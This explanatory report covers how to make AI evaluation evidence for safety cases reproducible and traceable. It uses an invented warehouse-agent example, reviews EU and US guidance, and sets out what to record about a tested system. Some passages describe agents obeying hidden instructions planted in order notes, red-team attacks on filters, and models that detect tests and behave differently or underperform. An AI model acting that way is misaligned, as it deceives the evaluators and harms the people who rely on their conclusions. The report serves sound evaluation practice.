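# Reproducibility and traceability of safety evidence from AI evaluations and simulations

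## What safety cases need from test results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas, the railways and high-rise housing each adopted it later, after disasters of their own, which for housing was the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that detailed rules fall behind a technology that changes quickly, so the regulator sets the goal and the developer, who knows the system best, has to show how the system meets it.

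Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now appear in the policies of leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Definitions of a safety case differ little. The one in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli and colleagues quote, limits the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) refers to safety "within a particular training or deployment context", so a case can also cover an unreleased model.

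Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking and that organisations mostly adopt them because they look sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted the danger that safety cases become mere paperwork. This is less likely if a sceptical reader can trace any claim to the test results that support it and check those results.

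### A small example

Suppose (the case is invented) that a warehouse operator wants a language-model agent to dispatch robot carts through aisles where people also walk. The top claim is that the agent is safe enough to route carts in this one warehouse, during staffed shifts, at no more than walking pace. Two sub-claims sit under it:

- The agent does not reopen a closed aisle because a hidden instruction in an order note tells it to. The evidence is an evaluation: engineers gave the agent 500 orders with such an instruction, and it reopened the aisle in 3 of them.
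- The agent's routes keep carts out of aisles where people are working. The evidence is a simulation: in 2 of 10,000 simulated shifts, a cart entered an occupied aisle.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give the usual names for these parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects those facts to the claim. In the warehouse case, the argument has to show why 3 failures in 500 are few enough and why the two sub-claims suffice for the top claim. They do not currently suffice, because neither covers a cart whose brakes fail.

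A reader who accepts the argument may still doubt the numbers. To check one, the reader has to follow a chain with six links.

| Link | In the example | If the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent does not reopen a closed aisle on a hidden instruction | Readers must guess which hazard the result bears on |
| Evidence item | 3 failures in 500 orders | The claim rests on assertion |
| Run | The 500 stored transcripts of one afternoon in May | The team may have picked its best afternoon |
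| Harness version | Version 2.3, which counts a timeout as a pass | Nobody can tell what "failure" meant |
| System under test | One model with its prompt, settings and routing tools | The score belongs to an unknown system |
| Deployed system | Whatever dispatches carts today | The score may belong to a system no longer in use |

### What the links consist of

The model at the centre of the system is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they largely determine how the model responds to an input. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights. A product name can refer to different snapshots over time, because the vendor can change the weights and keep the name. Lee and colleagues argue that older assurance methods fit AI badly partly because many applications run on a third party's proprietary model, which can change without notice, so the application's owner cannot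 freeze the configuration that passed the tests.

The system under test is everything whose behaviour the test measures, which is seldom the model alone. It also includes the settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes), the scaffold and any safeguards, such as a filter on outputs. The scaffold is the software that manages the model's context, tools and retries so that it can work over many steps.

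The test harness is the software and data that present the tasks to the tested system, run the environment, record what happens and score it. In the warehouse simulation, the harness includes the simulated people. When outputs are free text, the harness often includes a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. Replacing the judge model can change the measured failure rate even if the tested system's behavior stays the same.

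A run record holds the inputs, outputs, settings, versions and scores of one evaluation or simulation run. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check that they hold identical weights or test data. If the hashes don't match, they know that the files differ but not what the difference is.

A result's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people did to it afterwards. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a claim to the exact runs and versions behind it, and back. Reproducibility concerns how the results compare when somebody repeats the test. A result can have any of these properties without the others. If a vendor withdraws a model snapshot, for example, an old score may have perfect provenance even though nobody can repeat the run. A score that comes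 out the same every time is of little use if nobody recorded which claim it was meant to support.

### Competing definitions of reproducibility

Of the three words, "reproducibility" causes the most trouble, because different fields gave it different meanings before anybody applied it to AI evaluations.

Metrologists, who study measurement, use "reproducibility" for a degree of precision. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, whose definitions ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) reprints, both repeatability and reproducibility are forms of closeness of agreement between repeated measurements. Repeatability is the closeness when the procedure, operators, instrument, conditions and place stay the same over a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness when the places, operators and instruments differ. Both are quantities, which chemists who compare laboratories, for instance,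 report as standard deviations. For these chemists, the question of whether a result is reproducible is incomplete unless it specifies how close the agreement must be.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to research papers whose results another team has obtained. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced if a different team gets it with the authors' own artifacts (their software, scripts and data), and as replicated if the different team gets it with artifacts that it developed independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match usage in other sciences, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. It left the documents that already had badges unchanged, so a reader who sees "Results Replicated" on an older paper has to check the version number. In version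 1.0, which covers badges up to 14 May 2020, the phrase means that the second team used the authors' artifacts.

Many computational researchers define reproducibility more narrowly, as rerunning the original analysis on the original data and getting the original answer. This depends heavily on whether the files are complete and in order. Beyer and Winter (2025), in a tutorial on research artifacts in software engineering, cite the 2019 US National Academies report for the point that deficient artifacts are often the root cause of non-reproducibility.

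"We reproduced the result" could mean that someone recomputed an average or that a rival laboratory built its own test. The difference matters for a safety case, so this report uses four terms to distinguish such activities.

| Level | What happens | Who does it | Nearest term elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Scoring or analysing the stored outputs again, with no new run | Anyone with the run record | "Reproducibility" in the narrow computational sense |
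| Repeat | A new run with the same set-up | The same team | "Repeatability" for ACM and in metrology |
| Reproduction | A new run with the original set-up | A different team | "Reproduced" for ACM since 2020 |
| Replication | A new test of the same claim with a new set-up | A different team | "Replicated" for ACM since 2020; close to "reproducibility" in metrology |

Each level exposes a different kind of fault. In the warehouse, re-analysis of the 500 transcripts might turn up four timeouts that harness version 2.3 wrongly counted as passes. A repeat might give 6 failures where the first run gave 3, which would show how much the score depended on chance. A reproduction, in which the insurer's engineers run the operator's harness themselves, might show that the harness works only with a setting that the operator's team always changed by hand and never wrote down. But if all 500 order notes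 use the same clumsy wording for the hidden instruction, none of these checks will reveal that weakness in the test. Only engineers who write their own order notes are likely to find out that the agent obeys a better-worded instruction. ACM similarly calls success with author-supplied artifacts a weak form of confirmation, though a worthwhile first step, in its version 1.0 text.

How many of these levels a claim needs depends on what the claim is used to support. At any level, a rerun usually shouldn't be expected to match the original result exactly. ACM requires agreement "within a tolerance deemed acceptable for experiments of the given type", and adds that the differences should not change the paper's main claims. For safety evidence, the tolerance should be set before the rerun, because a team that has seen 6 failures instead of 3 has an incentive to decide that 6 is close enough.

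### Two kinds of traceability

Safety engineers and metrologists both prize traceability, and they mean different things by it.

In safety engineering, traceability refers to links between hazards, requirements, tests and results. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that looks for wildfires with a neural network. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The engineers derived requirements from this hazard, including that the service identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. Test results can then be checked against that requirement.

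Their example from medicine shows every link. A reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and reward, recommends doses of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause acute hypotension or a disturbed heart rhythm. The researchers measured this hazard by counting the cases in which consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The clinicians' decisions contained 60 such cases out of 2,160, or 3%. The model's recommendations for the same patients contained 756, or 35%. The researchers then added a penalty for large dose changes to the model's training objective, changed its inputs and retrained it. The count on the same cases fell to 170, or 8%.

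A reader can trace the penalty to the harm it is meant to prevent, and trace that harm to the 170 cases. A team can later use the same links to see which results a change affects. The links cannot show whether 8% is good enough, and it is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

In metrology, a measurement is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. A shop scale is trustworthy because someone checked it against test weights, a laboratory checked those weights against better ones, and so on up to a national institute and the definition of the kilogram. Every comparison adds uncertainty, and the documentation has to include the amount.

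AI evaluators can copy much of this. They can document each step between a model's output and a published score, and estimate the uncertainty each step adds. But they don't yet have an agreed reference standard at the top of the chain. No institute keeps a model whose true rate of obeying hidden instructions is generally accepted, so evaluators can't calibrate a harness against one before trusting its results. If two harnesses give 0.6% and 4% for the same snapshot, then at least one is wrong or they measure different things, but the comparison can't show which explanation is right or which harness is wrong. Human labels on a sample of outputs can serve as a local reference for a judge model, but labellers disagree, and each team chooses its own labellers.

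Lee and colleagues write that, without stable ground truth, teams often argue that a system is no worse than an existing human or automated one. In many cases, nobody formally certified that baseline. Such a comparison can be sound and still leave the absolute level of risk unknown.

### What current frameworks require of evidence

In the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) framework, Habli and colleagues divide the safety case for an AI system into four linked arguments. The first covers ethics, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The second comes under it and covers the whole system in its setting. The other two come under the second and cover the models inside the system, one for models built for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. In the warehouse, the hidden-instruction evaluation is evidence for the argument about the model, and the simulated shifts are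 evidence for the argument about the system.

Habli and colleagues treat safety as a property of a system in a context, so a score for a general-purpose model does not on its own show that anything is safe. For behaviour that is worrying in any context, such as a model hiding what it does during testing, they want high confidence that the model does not exhibit it, and then a risk assessment once it is decided where the model will be used. An evaluation report that names only the model gives assessors no starting point for that risk assessment.

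They also mark chosen places in the diagram of the argument with assurance claim points, each of which leads to a separate argument about how much confidence that part deserves. Their example is confidence that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. The method also suits reproducibility well, since a record that outside engineers reran the 500 orders and got agreement within the tolerance could be attached to the evaluation result in the same way.

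Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, collected up to August 2025, and found that many of the safety cases in them do not state whether the evidence is independent, recent or reproducible, what it covers, or how it links to the claims. They do not say how many, but they report that at most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after deployment. The sample consists of published work, including 35 preprints and several studies that are not about AI, so it provides little evidence about the files that companies keep internally.

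To remedy this, Lee and colleagues propose a template, a reusable outline of claims, arguments and evidence that a team fills in for its own system. The team must state the thresholds or comparators it relies on, the quality criteria for its evidence, and the events that would require it to validate the case again. For test results, the criteria are representative data, reproducible procedures and coverage of the situations in which the system will work. For simulations that estimate risk, they are transparent assumptions, calibration against empirical data and an analysis of how much the estimate changes when the inputs change. The warehouse operator would therefore need to provide some measurements of how real people move through the aisles, in addition to the 10,000 simulated shifts.

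Declaring a criterion gives an assessor something to hold the team to, but the template lists "reproducibility" without specifying a level. A team could therefore answer yes whether it had only re-scored its own transcripts or an independent team had fully replicated its result.

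## Deciding how reproducible the evidence for a claim must be

How reproducible the evidence must be depends on the claim. Few organisations can pay an outside team to replicate every number in a safety case, and most numbers don't need it. Some of the warehouse operator's results only help an engineer choose between two settings, while others justify letting people walk near moving carts.

### A procedure for choosing the level

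The first step is to list the claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a format for this list, which they call a claim inventory. They designed it for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but it suits a safety case equally well. For each claim, the team states the scope, the artefacts a reader would need to evaluate it, who may see those artefacts, and any uncertainty from limited access or from differences between the test and real use. The scope entry must specify which version the team tested (a launch candidate, say, or a version with its refusals relaxed), whether the test ran offline or in live use, and which other components were present, such as monitoring or escalation to a human.

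The wording of each claim should match the way people will use it. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from normative claims, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. They count a claim as normative if researchers use it in a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a mitigation is adequate. A 94% refusal rate reported in an appendix is therefore descriptive, but it becomes normative if an announcement cites it as grounds for release.

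How reproducible the evidence must be also depends on what would happen if the claim were wrong. The relevant questions are who will act on the claim, what the worst outcome could be, whether anyone would notice in time to reverse the decision, and whether anything else would still prevent the harm. For example, an error in the hidden-instruction evaluation is less dangerous if the carts have bumpers that cut the motor on contact.

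The next step is to choose the level of reproducibility. Each level exposes different faults, so the choice depends on which faults could make the claim wrong and which of those the people affected could not tolerate. The choice should also distinguish evidence that somebody could rerun, which requires storage and careful notes, from evidence that somebody has rerun, which also requires staff, computing time and often access to a confidential model.

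| If the claim is wrong | Level to ask for | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loses time or money and soon notices | Anyone with the records can re-analyse the result; the team has repeated the run at least once | Outputs, scoring script, versions of the model and harness |
| People could get hurt, but another barrier limits the harm or the owner can quickly withdraw the system | A different team has reproduced the result before deployment | Also everything needed to run the harness elsewhere, including steps that staff do by hand |
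| The harm would be severe or irreversible, and little else stands in its way | A different team has reproduced the result, and a team with its own test has replicated it | Also the definition of what the test measures, the threshold and the reason for it, and the attempts that the team discarded |

The boundaries between rows are a matter of judgement, but a team that has to record its choice for each claim will find it harder to spend all its effort on the results that are easiest to reproduce. If the evidence for a claim cannot reach the level the claim needs, the team has to find other evidence or make a weaker claim.

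### Three claims worked through

Suppose that the developer of the warehouse agent's language model publishes three claims about it. These are also invented.

The developer reports that the model correctly answered 355 of the 500 questions in a public logistics benchmark, or 71%. If this score is wrong, the operator might buy a slightly worse model and would probably find out during trials. The developer should keep the version of the question set it used, the prompts and settings, the 500 answers and the scoring script. Anyone with access to the model can then reproduce the score with little effort, but it matters little whether someone does so before publication. If the operator uses the 71% to justify removing the human dispatcher, however, the score becomes part of a normative claim and needs the scrutiny required for such claims.

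The developer also claims that the model is below the dangerous-capability threshold for helping a novice make a chemical weapon. It had set the threshold at solving 50% of 200 laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and the model solved 76, or 38%. If the claim is wrong, the developer will release the model without the precautions that crossing the threshold would have triggered, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back.

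A claim that a capability is absent depends on how hard the testers tried to find it. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools, more attempts and sometimes further training. Suppose that 30 of the 124 failures were refusals. If a version without refusals had solved all 30 tasks, it would have scored 53%, which is over the threshold. A reproduction would not reveal this because it would give about 38% again. The claim needs a replication in which a different team tries to raise the score, using its own prompts and a version with the refusals removed. The records must include the threshold and the reason for it, dated before the test, along with the number of refusals and every elicitation method tried. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers almost never publish the protocol or the threshold rationale for claims of this type.

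The last claim is that the safeguards are adequate. The developer's filter stopped 4,950 of 5,000 known attack prompts, or 99%. Whether this is adequate depends on the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a filter that blocks one prompt may block all its variants. But the calculation shows why a 99% block rate might be adequate against a curious user who tries once and far from adequate against someone with time to make hundreds of attempts.

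Reproducing the 99% would be a useful check on the harness but would add little to the case for adequacy. That case needs a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to write its own attacks. The records should include the exact configuration of the safeguards, how much time and how many attempts the red team had, which attacks succeeded, and what attack success rate the developer considers tolerable and why. Someone may also publish a new attack technique the following month, which would weaken the claim even though the system had not changed.

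### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that current practice is the opposite of this procedure. In most of machine learning, they write, the norm that others should be able to rerun a result gets stronger as the claim becomes more consequential. They think this relationship is often reversed in frontier model safety, and they call this an "evidential inversion".

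Vishwarupe and colleagues rank five types of claim to support this. For a standard result in image recognition, researchers usually publish the code, the weights and a fixed test set. For a capability benchmark, they often release the prompts. Safety evaluations typically come as a summary statistic, and red-team findings on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as prose without a protocol. The top-ranked claim is a conclusion in a model card (a developer's published description of a model) that systemic risk is low, and for this Vishwarupe and colleagues see almost no method that a reader could trace.

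Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as their example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and both AISI and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the model independently. But key sections of the risk assessment are redacted, and third parties cannot reproduce the claims that matter for safety.

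The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the five-step ranking suggests. Vishwarupe and colleagues assigned the ratings, from "high" to "near zero", by judgment rather than by counting claims. They drew partly on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and none adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test data. The index scores companies rather than individual claims, so it can't show that reproducibility falls as the stakes rise. Claims about systemic risk also combine many tests and often involve hazardous material, unlike image-recognition results. These differences could explain the pattern more than any reluctance to disclose does. Whatever the cause, anyone deciding whether to rely on such a claim faces the same problem.

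### Shrinking the claim to fit the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose "right-scaling", in which the strength of a claim depends on who can review its evidence. They define three disclosure tiers: public release, confidential review, and no outside access. If outsiders can't see the evidence for a claim even in confidence, the claim may stay in the paper as context, but it cannot support statements such as "below threshold" or "mitigations adequate".

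Under the rule, the invented developer would replace "The model is below our chemical-weapons threshold" with "In an internal test that no outsider has reviewed, with refusals left on, the model solved 38% of our tasks". The second sentence may be true and useful, but it doesn't give a regulator enough reason to accept a release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an imaginary paper whose main claim is that a model stays below a capability threshold on 2,400 private prompts. A confidential panel finds the claim adequately supported, with caveats. One caveat is that the judge model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation does not account for this error. At the same rate, about 190 of the 2,400 scores would be in doubt. Whether the claim still holds depends on how far the model was from the threshold, which the example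 does not specify. So reviewer access alone does not justify a full-strength claim. Authors should also weaken the claim to reflect any measurement error they have left out.

The rule also needs an exception before it is safe to use in a safety case. As written, it makes evidence that nobody can review insufficient for any claim about crossing a threshold, which seems to include the claim that a model has crossed it. A developer with private evidence that its model is dangerous would then have to soften its warning. It makes more sense to discount unreviewable evidence only when it is reassuring, because false reassurance can lead to deaths, while a false alarm usually only causes delay.

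### Objections to the proposal

Details of a weapons-related test could help people build weapons, but Vishwarupe and colleagues don't ask for them to be published. Ethics boards already review patient data in confidence, and cleared experts review classified work for defence agencies. Confidential review is a good solution wherever a qualified outsider can get access. Where none can, a developer can still rely on its evidence for its own decisions, but it has no good grounds for asking others to do so, even if the evidence is excellent.

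Two further objections about incentives are that companies can make safety claims without a conference's approval, and that stricter standards might drive them away from peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS for the legitimacy, and that a company's inability to offer even confidential review "is information about the claim". These replies are weaker. Their own example, the Mythos Preview documents, consists of company publications. A company may also be unable to share evidence because of a contract or a privacy law, which has little to do with the evidence's quality. But the objections have less force for safety cases than for conference papers, because a customer, an insurer or a regulator can refuse to accept a safety case.

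Critics may also worry that reviewers will leak secrets or get too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge these risks and propose fixed terms, recusal rules and access logs. They would start with at most five papers per conference cycle, so very few claims could receive confidential review at first.

The remaining, deeper objection is that reproducibility presupposes a fixed test setting, whereas users, attackers and surrounding software change constantly. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that the scope statement confines each claim to the setting of its test, which makes the uncertainty about deployment traceable but does not eliminate it. This is a fair defence of the inventory, but it also means accepting that a result can be perfectly reproducible and still not support the conclusion people want to draw.

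### What rules and guidance require

The binding text in the European Union is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It does not mention reproducibility. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

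The details are in a voluntary code, which the European Commission (2025) confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the Article 55 duties. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can demonstrate this by other means.

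Appendix 3 of that chapter requires signatories to ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting and free from methodological faults. External validity means that they can represent the model's behaviour outside that setting. Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), technology policy fellows at the research organisation RAND, had earlier proposed these three criteria and a fourth, portability. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter's English text and glossary.

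This definition covers repeats and reproductions but not replications, and it does not require anyone to rerun anything. A provider can cite a reproduction by an independent third party, give the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or rely on publicly available interfaces, standards and tools. Public interfaces are a weak guarantee of reproducibility, since the vendor can change the model behind them.

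Other parts of Appendix 3 partly fill the gap. Signatories must use elicitation at least as good as that of the misuse actors they are worried about. They must also test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and test them more thoroughly the more the risk decision depends on them. Finally, they must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody suitable. An independent evaluator who designs a new test is in effect doing a replication.

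The frequent "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run during development need not meet Appendix 3 at all, which is reasonable as long as nobody later cites one as evidence for release. Signatories must keep documentation, including a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. However, nobody can later re-score a test from that description without the stored outputs.

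American guidance is less settled. On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its practices are voluntary, and comments closed on 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version had appeared by early October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces another draft, which describes a four-stage method for fitting tests to an organisation's objectives. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October 2026.

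New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing. The state has since amended the Act, so developers should check the amended text before assuming that it requires such records.

The most practical document is the July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is voluntary and builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that evaluators define what they intend to measure before running any tests, explain why the chosen tasks measure it, and keep full logs that include the versions and settings used. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of test items and reporting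 results on another, because tuning a prompt to the final questions can inflate the score.

That guidance covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out safeguard testing, agents, studies of how much a model helps human users, and the interpretation of results.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Which of the three worked claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Threshold and safeguards, in general terms |
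| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3 | Voluntary | Threshold and safeguards, in some detail |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft | Mainly the benchmark score |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft | Any of them, through the choice of test |
| International Network's best practice | Voluntary | The benchmark score and parts of the threshold claim |

The most detailed instructions therefore apply to the claim that needs them least. The Code requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, but a developer that wants to show that its safeguards are adequate has no agreed protocol for these tests.

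### When a reproducible result does not support the claim

A repeatable measurement can still rely on a faulty instrument, as the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. It contains 500 real programming problems. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

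Such a test will reject the same correct fix every time, so repeating the evaluation would confirm the score, as would reproducing it in another laboratory. OpenAI found the fault by having people read the problems and their tests rather than rerunning the benchmark.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to show faults. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Suppose a developer treats 90% as the threshold for dangerous programming ability. If the flawed tests rejected every correct fix, a model that solved all 500 problems would score no more than about 84% and appear to fall below the threshold. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which tends to raise scores. Because one error lowers scores and the other raises them, both by unknown amounts, there is no simple way to correct the score.

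A score can also mislead even when every test item is sound. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and require different calculations. Rerunning the logistics benchmark gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those 500 questions, but a buyer who wants to know how it will do on similar questions needs an estimate that also includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen.

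Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. It occurs when a model picks up signs that its input comes from a test, and it can change how the model behaves. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concludes that models now distinguish between evaluation and deployment and change their behaviour to match. The EU Code's definition of deception includes underperforming after detecting an evaluation, and signatories must use techniques that minimise this risk.

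Suppose all 500 order notes in the warehouse evaluation come from a customer called Test Company Ltd, and the agent reopens the closed aisle 3 times. When the engineers replace that name with the names of real customers and change nothing else, the agent reopens the aisle 25 times. The first result is reproducible, but it is the wrong number for the safety case because real orders don't come from Test Company Ltd. A replication would expose the problem only if the second team's notes lacked similar clues that the orders were part of a test.

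The threshold claim looks better supported than it is if the model underperforms on the chemistry tasks, and so does the safeguards claim if the model refuses harmful requests more often in tests than in ordinary use. Both errors favour release. A separate filter that only matches prohibited words is less vulnerable because it does not adjust to signs of a test.

Evaluators can search transcripts for passages where a model mentions that it may be in a test, and the International Network recommends that they report any they find. It also warns that finding none doesn't rule out awareness, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. A direct check is to run matched versions of a task with and without the suspected clues, as the warehouse engineers did, though this only works for clues that somebody has thought of. A developer that has not made such a comparison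 should list that among the uncertainties in its claim inventory and limit its claim about safeguards to behaviour under test.

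## Identifying the system that was tested

A claim about one version of a system is of little use if readers can't tell which version was tested, and the model's name is rarely enough to identify it. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the change from outside and matched it to an entry in the company's changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). An evaluation script that used the old name in February would have scored the new model.

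Two companies can also serve different systems under one name on the same day. Many companies host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that these hosts differ in the variants they offer and in how much text the model can process at once. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) therefore evaluate endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests, rather than models. They define each endpoint by its provider, model, product version, numerical precision, decoding settings and region.

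Agents need a longer description. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, an essay from the organisation TAIRC, adds the system instructions, tool permissions, retrieval configuration and any software that transforms a prompt or response. If a vendor hides some of these, the record should list them as unknown.

### The layers and what to record

The record should first identify the model's weights, including the snapshot and any adapter (a small file of extra weights that the server loads on top). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and can affect the model's output well beyond the subject of those examples. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on computer code also detectably changed its continuations of Wikipedia passages.

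Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight. Quantisation reduces this number to save memory. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding involved in quantisation can change the model's answers. Evaluators should record the format, the quantisation method and whether the server quantises the weights as it loads them. If it does, the file on disk doesn't show the precision in use.

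The inference engine is the software that runs a model's weights. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on six engines, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark on the reference engine, but only 61.9% on Ollama, another engine. This 16.6-point gap was the extreme case, and without Ollama it would have been 4.9 points. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points.

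More worryingly for safety evidence, the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report the engine. A record should give the engine's name, version and launch options, since some of the differences came from defaults and optional speed-ups. It should also give the type and number of processors.

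A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template adds the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. Inference engines can apply their own templates, so evaluators should save the template file and, for a few test items, the exact text that reached the model.

The model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens or discourage repetition. Providers seldom document the settings they use. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. The record should include every setting, even those the evaluators left at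 the default. It should also include the limit on output length and the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers.

A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's model Grok on X. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Evaluators should keep the full text of the prompt and note whether the provider adds its own instructions.

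The record of a system's safeguards needs each filter's version and threshold, and whether it checks inputs, outputs or both. Recording only whether a filter was on or off is not enough, because one that blocks everything with a risk score above 0.5 stops more than one that blocks only above 0.9.

The remaining layers are the scaffold, the tools and the retrieval data (the documents or databases the system consults while it works). Evaluators should record the version of the scaffold's code, its retry limits, the description and permissions of each tool, and a dated copy or hash of the retrieval data. In the warehouse, the retrieval data includes the floor map, and an agent using a map from March would have the wrong layout if an aisle closed in April.

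### With access to the weights

An evaluator who has the weights can compute a hash of every file. Large models come in several files, so the record should list all of them, along with the configuration and the tokenizer.

Some engines need the weights in another file format. The converted file has a different hash even if every number in it is the same, so the record needs the hashes from before and after the conversion, along with the conversion command. A hash also shows only what was in a file, not which file the server loaded. The evaluation software should therefore compute the hash on the machine that runs the test, just before the test starts. (A cryptographic signature can additionally show who vouches for the file.)

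### When someone else hosts the model

With a hosted model, the evaluator can't hash the model and has to rely on identifiers. A snapshot identifier, which often contains a date, should always refer to the same snapshot, whereas the vendor can point an alias at a newer snapshot at any time. The evaluator should use the snapshot identifier in requests, save the model identifier returned with each response, and record the provider, endpoint, region and time of every request.

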